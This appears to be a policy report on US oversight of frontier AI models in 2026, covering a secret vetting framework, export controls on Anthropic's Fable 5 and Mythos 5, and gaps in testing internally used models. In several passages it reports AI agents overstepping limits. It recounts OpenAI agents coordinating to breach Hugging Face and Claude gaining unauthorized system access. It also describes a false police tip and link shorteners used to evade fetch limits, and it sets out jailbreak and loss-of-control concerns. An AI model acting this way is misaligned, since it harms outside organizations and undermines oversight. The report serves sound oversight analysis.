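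The exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend. Three people described it to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), argued that a voluntary review was never the right tool for Chinese open models, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. That is true of Chinese companies, but American companies publish open models too. A developer can't recall an open model or add safeguards to copies others hold, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. If open models keep catching up with closed ones as quickly as the UK institute has found, an exempt model will have the skills that make a closed model covered today within a year.

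### Has anyone published or leaked it?

The full text of the August framework doesn't appear to be public. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released it. The White House unveiled another executive order and an industry accord on September 29 (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), but did not release the framework with them. Conner found on October 13 that it was still unreleased.

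Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. It sued the agencies on September 1 (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The nonprofit argued in its complaint that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The government soon produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

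The two sides agreed in September on what the government would produce, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the administration withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the accompanying index, which describes each record without disclosing its contents. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31.

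The index also contains new information about how officials choose trusted partners. It lists 28 records, all but one of them emails, notifying AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The names came from confidential customer lists sent to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. So companies apparently propose their own customers, and the government approves some or all of them. The order lists the National Cyber Director only as someone to consult, but that office seems to have become central to the process.

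The earliest of these messages dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework and around the time OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved partners. Officials were evidently choosing partners before they had finished writing the rules for choosing them. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May 24 and withheld that as well.

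### The government's reasons for secrecy

In August an official told Axios that the White House wouldn't necessarily broadcast information "just because things are unclassified." The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. Officials had told companies at the same time that they would hold a public event to promote it.

In the October letter, the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information. It also invoked the confidentiality of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice, and cited commercial confidentiality for the messages about partners. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6.

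The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the August remark, because that exemption protects only classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official who made the remark may have been imprecise. If the framework was already classified in August, everyone who read it at the White House should have had a clearance, and nobody has said publicly whether they did.

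Some of the secrecy makes sense. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and attackers could learn from a published test which skills the NSA considers most dangerous. Spies could use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to break into to reach an unreleased model. These arguments are much weaker for the basic procedure, such as how a company applies, which offices see the model and how long they keep it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling". Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have sent the White House a letter asking it to release the document.

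### Smaller developers

Companies that officials didn't invite complain that they can't join a program whose terms they haven't seen. Industry figures told Semafor that such firms may not opt in for that reason. Because the program is voluntary, this secrecy could reduce the number of models the government gets to test.

Nolan reports that some developers of open models aren't sure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. They fear that customers will see closed models as "government-approved" and come to prefer them. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the framework also favors large companies in general, which have read the rules while most others have not.

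Nolan also reports the opposite view, that the exemption could help companies catch up with the leaders because they will face fewer regulatory obstacles. A company whose models are far from the frontier also loses little by missing the meeting. The complaint is strongest for a developer close to the threshold. Such a developer may have to decide whether to involve the NSA in its product launch without knowing what the agency would do with the model, while its larger competitors had a chance to edit the draft.

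The order's text lets any company release a model without asking permission, so Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, goes too far if he means the text when he calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The phrase more fairly describes how officials treated GPT-5.6, when the government approved individual customers before the framework was finished.

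### Coverage gaps and the NSA's two jobs

In July, the Congressional Research Service identified two possible gaps besides companies' freedom to decline. The criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and the review might be too short. Officials seem to have opened the first gap when they exempted open models. Whether the review is too short depends on the test. The UK institute's work with OpenAI suggests that 30 days is long enough to measure a skill with existing tests, but probably too short to find most of the ways around new safeguards.

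The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that Trump provided no new money and left unclear what resources the benchmark would need. It is concerned that federal systems would attract hackers by holding sensitive details about several companies' models in one place. The framework's access logs and secure storage may be a response to this concern.

Senator Josh Hawley supported the order, but a bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal would make reviews mandatory and give them to the Energy Department (Roll Call (2026)). The bill would deal with companies that decline review, but it would not by itself ensure that the reviewers' judgments were sound.

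The Federation of American Scientists focuses on this last problem, arguing that because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the NSA would classify a dangerous model as not covered, and the developer would have no reason to object.

The federation's remedy is to have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofit or university-run organizations that do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their funding contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still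 make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does.

This would be an improvement, because a second group of cleared experts could rerun the tests and challenge the results. But the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the state, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pick them and already funds them. The federation counts their working relationships with the security agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help the work start quickly, but they could also make a center reluctant to tell an important client that its benchmark is wrong. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want a model for the skills it is supposed to treat as a danger. An assessor who reported to Congress as well as to the Defense Department would be better placed to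 point out such problems.

### Hacking skill and disobedience

The order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack when asked, not how likely it is to do something nobody asked for. The order would therefore cover a model that is very skilled at hacking and always follows instructions, but not a less skilled one that often ignores them, even if thousands of businesses were about to give that model access to their systems.

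OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates the difference. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models were responsible. OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when AI agents that were struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, Nolan reports. The agents then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A hacking benchmark could have shown that they could find exploits, but not that they would organize themselves this way or attack an outside company.

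Government testers may still notice such behavior while measuring something else, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5 that same month, but the order doesn't assign anyone to look for it. According to Axios, the final version of the framework shown to companies also had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release.

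## Who learns the results, and what can the government do with them?

When the US center finds a weakness in an unreleased model, the developer hears about it and often fixes it. The finding can also go to the agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce, to the commerce secretary and, since autumn 2026, informally to the White House. The public could see some of the results until officials stopped most publication in June 2026. That same month, the administration forced two Anthropic models off the market within hours. It appears to have acted on a warning from another company, and the center's tests seem to have had little influence.

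### The halt on publication

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on June 9, 2026, that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The officials were reportedly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

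Withholding some results may be justified, because attackers could use a detailed report on a dangerous skill to choose which model to steal. The case is much weaker for models that anyone can download, since attackers can test those themselves and secrecy mainly keeps the results from businesses. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross in a June 26 letter to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd pointed to its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helps American businesses avoid unsafe products.

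The halt was not total. In July the center and the UK institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited the assessment in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13. But he complained that the center no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although Trump had told it to study this in his AI Action Plan. He asked Lutnick to justify the halt by September 1.

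### Directors and money

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter repeats reports that the White House forced Fall out too, but a Commerce Department official said the appointment was always temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the post was still vacant.

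Somebody has to take unwelcome results to a cabinet secretary, and an acting director with a much larger organization to run has less time to do that. Burns's removal, whatever the reason for it, may also have made any successor more cautious.

The center has about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That is its regular $10 million plus half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer calculates that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the center's funding to $20 million and make it permanent in law. The bill would make the center harder to close, but wouldn't oblige anyone to act on its findings.

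### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported on November 8. The account doesn't identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics worry that political staff could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. The White House also has reason to prefer favorable findings, since it wants American companies to stay ahead of China. Informal reporting adds to these worries because it may leave no record of who received a finding or asked for a change. However, nobody has publicly identified a finding that the White House altered.

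Others think being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A small office that can't give orders needs the attention of people who can. The UK institute is close to the head of government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute now sits in the Cabinet Office. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

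The British institute still publishes a great deal, so outsiders can compare what ministers claim with what the testers found. The American center, by contrast, moved closer to the White House a few months after officials stopped most of its publications. If someone softened a finding, people outside the government would have no original to compare it with. A direct connection to the White House would therefore be easier to defend if the center could publish again.

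### What Congress receives

No congressional committee is publicly known to receive the classified test results routinely. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, annual reports on testing went to the president, but Trump ended the reports. Individual members of Congress do learn some things. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into classified government systems.

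Yet Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration on August 3 which agencies and officials evaluate models and decide on restrictions. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, 2026). The question would be odd if their committees were receiving regular reports from the testers, although senators sometimes ask publicly about things they already know privately to get the answer on the record. Budd and Khanna both cited press reports when they asked about the publication halt, which suggests that members of both parties learned of it from the news.

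### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to selected cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

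Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials, and Trump agreed it was serious, as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS.

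Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 that afternoon. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that Lutnick signed the letter, which required the company to get an individual export license before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, although the legal definition exempts permanent US residents. Read literally, it also covered the British government's testers. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable.

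### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sends these letters privately to tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period usually required for a new regulation. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

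Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lutnick had cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds his use of the regulation odd, because the order covered foreigners from every country and Lutnick did not identify any military intelligence use.

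It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States legally exports it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably qualify, but an ordinary user gets answers without seeing the weights. The export-control office has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

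The department could reply that a rival with access to a model's answers can copy many of its abilities through distillation. That risk is real, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. In response, Harvard Law Review compares models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed export rule excludes finished programs. On that reasoning, an answer shouldn't count as a release of the model just because answers can be used to copy it.

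In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible. He suggested that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But he pointed out that in January the House had felt the need to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. Lutnick's letter covered whole models, which fits poorly with a theory about particular answers.

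The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and the administration lifted the controls a week later. The order had already worked by then, because Anthropic complied the evening it was issued. The law was unsettled, and a developer that refused to comply would have faced penalties if it lost in court.

### The reason for the order

Lutnick gave Anthropic no details of the security concern in his letter. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, later gave the government's side, saying that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the flaw could give someone a working cyberweapon.

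Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work from Fable. It repeated their tests on other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, also produced the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the dispute for the Wall Street Journal, told PBS that many security experts who had seen the Amazon report thought the order was an overreaction.

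If they were right, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used a model that was still on sale. A stronger argument for acting quickly is that one successful jailbreak might lead to others, and Fable's underlying model was far better at hacking than its competitors. Officials might reasonably have wanted a few days to check this. That would explain a brief pause better than 18 days of controls. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

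### The part played by government tests

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control office, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his office had done its own analysis, Kessler said that the US center, another part of the department, handles such assessments. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, had not formally reviewed the order because the law didn't require it.

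Transformer describes a much smaller role for the center. The center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But according to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others.

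The timing supports Transformer's account. The government tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch and let the launch go ahead. Officials intervened three days later, on the day Jassy contacted them. The center may have checked Amazon's findings that afternoon, which would make Kessler's answer technically correct, but nobody has published such an evaluation.

Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later, improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's best-qualified testers had evidence against the order, at least regarding the safeguards. But this account comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a favorable result, and the publication halt kept the center from issuing its own report.

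### How the controls ended

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The drawback was that it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company also made four commitments to the government:

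- It would give designated agencies more early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

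Neither side has published a list of conditions for lifting the controls, so it's unclear whether these commitments were among them. Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The new classifier was more clearly part of the settlement, since the company developed it with the government to address the problem officials had raised. Politics also seems to have mattered. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

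Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Three weeks earlier, the model had not needed anyone's approval. Trump's June 2 order had explicitly avoided creating a licensing requirement for new models, but export controls gave the government something close to one, which covered two models and lasted less than three weeks.

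### Tester, customer and opponent

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in March. According to Gizmodo, the designation came after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls in June as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

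Yet the Pentagon's own National Security Agency was using Mythos. On June 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some of the agency had lost access to the newer model, Mythos 5. The export controls were still in force that day and Anthropic had suspended Mythos 5 for all customers, so it's hard to say how much of the loss was due to the Pentagon dispute. Either way, government cyber specialists lost a tool they were using while the government was fighting with its supplier.

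On August 27, US District Judge Rita Lin struck down Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under one law, along with Hegseth's instruction that military contractors boycott the company. Lin cited the government's use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that its security concerns were genuine. A second designation, under a different procurement law, remained before a federal appeals court in Washington. In early September, Lutnick described Anthropic and the government as "in tune together". A day later, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, who considered the two statements contradictory.

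The NSA helps decide which models count as dangerous, uses one of them in its own work, and answers to a department that has tried to exclude that model's developer. Large governments often disagree internally, and there's nothing improper about the state buying a product it also inspects. But when the government restricts a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is responding to a test result, a contract dispute or the wishes of a rival supplier. A published finding would let people judge whether the danger justified the restriction.

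### An order without a procedure

The June order shows that existing laws let the government halt a company's distribution of a model within hours. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could force the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know what could happen if they ignore the process in Trump's executive order, because his office has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. His answer makes it hard to regard the review as fully voluntary.

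But companies still don't know which test result would lead to an order. The five senators asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable capability. They also asked whether a company can present its own evidence or appeal, and how officials record the changes they request from developers. They argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's stock price roughly doubled after the June order.

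Uncertainty could also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon's researchers did what outside testers are supposed to do, and as a result their company's partner lost its main new product for 18 days. The next researcher who finds a narrow jailbreak may hesitate to tell the government, or a developer may be slower to let partners look for one. A published severity scale, like the one Anthropic is now drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, would reduce this problem if officials agreed to use it.

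Export controls are also a poor tool for stopping a company from using a model internally, because an export needs a foreign recipient. Lutnick's order did restrict internal use at Anthropic, since it barred foreign employees who weren't permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But American staff could legally have kept using Mythos 5 to write code, run experiments and help build its successor throughout those 18 days. If Merrow, the invented company from earlier sections, let only its American employees use its Heron model, the same order would change nothing, even if officials knew that Heron existed.

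## What do government testers not see?

Officials can't test or restrict Merrow's Heron model unless they know it exists, and they usually hear about a model because its developer is preparing to release it. A company may use a model internally for months before then, or never release it at all. When officials do test a model, they see one version under one set of conditions. The company may then retrain it, connect it to new tools and run thousands of copies at once.

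### Testing after months of internal use

Suppose Merrow's researchers start using Heron on March 1. They let it write training code, run experiments overnight and prepare data for the next model. Merrow plans to give Heron to 20 security companies on July 1 and to the public later in the summer. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before partners get it, so government testers get access to Heron no earlier than June 1. By then, Merrow's staff have been using it for three months.

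A problem that testers find in June may already have spread. If Heron tends to leave security holes in the code it writes, Merrow's own systems will contain three months' worth of those holes, and postponing the launch won't remove them. Heron may also have helped train its successor. Anthropic launched four versions of its Mythos model between April 7 and November 9, 2026, about ten weeks apart on average. If Merrow works at a similar pace, its researchers may have moved on to a stronger model by June, and the government would be testing the company's second-best model.

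If Merrow postpones the partner release, the window opens later too. If it decides in May that Heron would cost too much to run for customers, the window never opens, even though the researchers keep using the model every day. The government would miss Heron because of a sales decision that didn't change how dangerous the model was inside the company.

Merrow could go to the government earlier. The order lets developers ask about models still in development, and Anthropic has already shared versions of Claude that early. But an early test takes up engineers' time and tells officials about a model that competitors haven't heard of. It may also produce an awkward finding before the company has decided what to do with the model. White House officials have encouraged developers to submit models close to release, so a company can follow their advice and still get its test late.

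### Models with no release date

In October 2026, Anthropic used an internal model to settle a famous question in theoretical computer science about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. Computer scientists widely believed that the number of steps needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. A research model found the core of the method on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the company published the paper on October 27. An internal model at OpenAI reached a similar result at about the same time.

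No government tester is publicly known to have seen Anthropic's research model. The paper doesn't mention government testing, but a mathematics paper would have no reason to. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9. The institute may have seen a similar model if the research model was an early version of Mythos 5.2, but it may have seen nothing like it if the research model was a separate and stronger system. Anthropic's description of "an internal Claude research model" fits both possibilities.

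Anthropic has also described an unreleased research version of Claude that, by August 2026, had found a new bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An employee who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. When the employee asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each take on part of a job.

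In September, Anthropic reported that an internal research model had made more than 30 open-source biology models about four times as fast on average, in just under four weeks. Scientists use these models to predict and design proteins and other biological molecules. Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most powerful released model at the time, had sped up seven such models by up to 2.5 times, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). This isn't a controlled comparison, because the internal model may have had more time or better tools, but it suggests that Anthropic's staff had a better model than Mythos 5.1, the one the UK institute missed that month.

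On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a new theoretical way to attack mathematical problems used in encryption. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption*. At least one official had probably heard about this before the announcement, since governments depend on encryption too. But an official who learns of one result still can't test what else the model can do.

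These cases are probably not typical of internal use. A company has good reason to publicize a theorem or a useful scientific tool. It has much less reason to announce that a model has become better at designing training runs, although that information would be more useful to a government trying to judge how fast AI is advancing.

### The case for testing earlier

Most product testing happens before sale because the buyer is the person in danger. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for children's toys, and argues that the same approach is inadequate for AI. Unlike a toy, a model can do harm before it has any customers. A foreign government might steal its weights, an employee might misuse it, or the model might act against its instructions while it has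 access to the company's systems.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* made a longer version of the argument in April 2025. It predicted that companies would use their most advanced future systems internally before anyone else got them. A system that is good at AI research may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, because it can help build a better system, which can then do the same. Apollo was particularly concerned about two outcomes. The company might eventually lose control of its systems if a misaligned model working on its own successors passed on its goals or weakened the controls on them. The company might also gain an enormous advantage over competitors and governments while outsiders saw only its ordinary products. Apollo called the governance of internally used systems "a critical blind spot".

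Anthropic's use of Mythos during the model's own development fits Apollo's prediction. Later writing has focused more on what the rules should be. Kwon and Casper looked at American and European rules from 2025 and found three weaknesses. The rules are unclear about whether they cover internal systems, they rely on checks at a single point in time, and regulators lack the information to know what to ask about. Charnock and colleagues worked out what a developer should disclose, and to whom.

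How fast the process could go is less certain. Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain was reported by its employees, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. An outside tester would also struggle to measure the gain, because a model's effect on research depends on the company's staff, computing power and other tools.

Internal use is also safer than public release in some ways. The company knows who the users are, runs the model on its servers and can switch it off. A stranger can't ask the model for help with a biological weapon, because only employees have access. For that kind of misuse, a test shortly before release is reasonable, provided the testers have enough time. The argument for earlier testing is strongest for the risks that the model is stolen or misbehaves inside the company. Testing the model's hacking ability would help with both, since it indicates what a thief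 would gain and how easily the model might get past the company's controls. So the government already has some of the right tests, and the main problem is that it may run them several months late.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Private evaluators have recently been given more access to a developer than any government tester is publicly known to have had. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators can see evidence too sensitive to publish, then report their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

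Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. These conversations could be as valuable as the computer access, because an evaluator who talks with engineers may hear about a model that nobody thought to list.

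METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. The company can require METR to remove material in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are much clearer than anything known about the US center's right to publish.

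Before METR's team moved in, the outside group's request for records led Anthropic to discover an incident it had overlooked. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

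In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company said each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The agreed scope could matter most for internal-only models. An assessor invited to study one safety method might do it very well and never learn what another research team is running.

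The companies invited these evaluators in, and no published term requires them to report to a government. They may also lack knowledge that officials have. METR's researchers can see how Anthropic uses an internal model, but a cleared weapons specialist at NNSA can better judge whether the model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous. Nobody is publicly known to have both inside access and classified weapons knowledge. A draft bill in Congress would place government evaluators inside companies, which could give the same people both.

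### California's confidential reports

One government office does have a legal right to information about internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

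The office must restrict these reports to staff with a specific need to know, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. So the state already runs a small confidential reporting system for internal models without using classification.

In the earlier example, Merrow's researchers started using Heron on March 1. If the company followed the standard schedule, a summary covering Heron could reach California by the end of June. That is no faster than the federal window, but the summary would arrive even if Merrow had cancelled the launch. SB 53 also applies whether or not Merrow is on good terms with the White House.

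California officials read about the model without running it. They rely on the company's summary of its own assessment, so if Merrow's staff overlooked a danger, the summary will omit it too. Their office mainly coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 doesn't give it a testing laboratory. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Those penalties should discourage a company from lying, but they can't improve a poor assessment.

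A federal tester could use the summaries to decide which models to ask for. For example, if California learned that Merrow had assessed a model unknown to the US center, it could tell the center, which could then ask to test the model. No such exchange is publicly known to exist, and the center would still need Merrow's consent.

### What one test of one version misses

A model can change after a test, as Mythos Preview did between the UK institute's hacking tests in spring 2026, and better notice of new models would not solve that problem. A company can also make a model more dangerous without retraining it. If Merrow lets Heron approve its own changes to the company's code after a government test, Merrow can still truthfully say that the government has tested this model, because the weights are the same. But the test didn't show what Heron would do with its new permissions.

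Large numbers of copies of a model can create problems that one copy doesn't. A test of a single agent would have missed the cooperation among the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The 60 subagents that worked on the Riemann hypothesis used the same ability harmlessly. Cooperation lets agents do things that one agent can't, which makes it useful to companies but also complicates testing.

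Testers can also miss rare behavior that shows up only over many more runs. The three break-ins that Anthropic first found among its 141,000 transcripts amount to one in 47,000. If that rate held elsewhere, a tester who ran a model 1,000 times would have only about a 2 percent chance of seeing a break-in, while a company that ran it a million times should expect about 21. But the rate depends heavily on the setup. In the UK institute's July tests, models went beyond their instructions in about one run in 12.

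The developer's use of a model in its own research may be the hardest use to test. If Heron helps choose which experiments Merrow runs, a slight bias toward certain results could affect the next model without any single action looking wrong. Testers could give Heron sample research tasks, but they would need to follow real projects for months to find out whether its advice had made the next model less safe.

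### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and falsely indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. They then found it in the site's records, labeled as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

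The Business Times reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The notification actually came 81 days after the submission.

Anthropic disclosed the case two days later, along with other things Claude had done on real websites and servers during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on the pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

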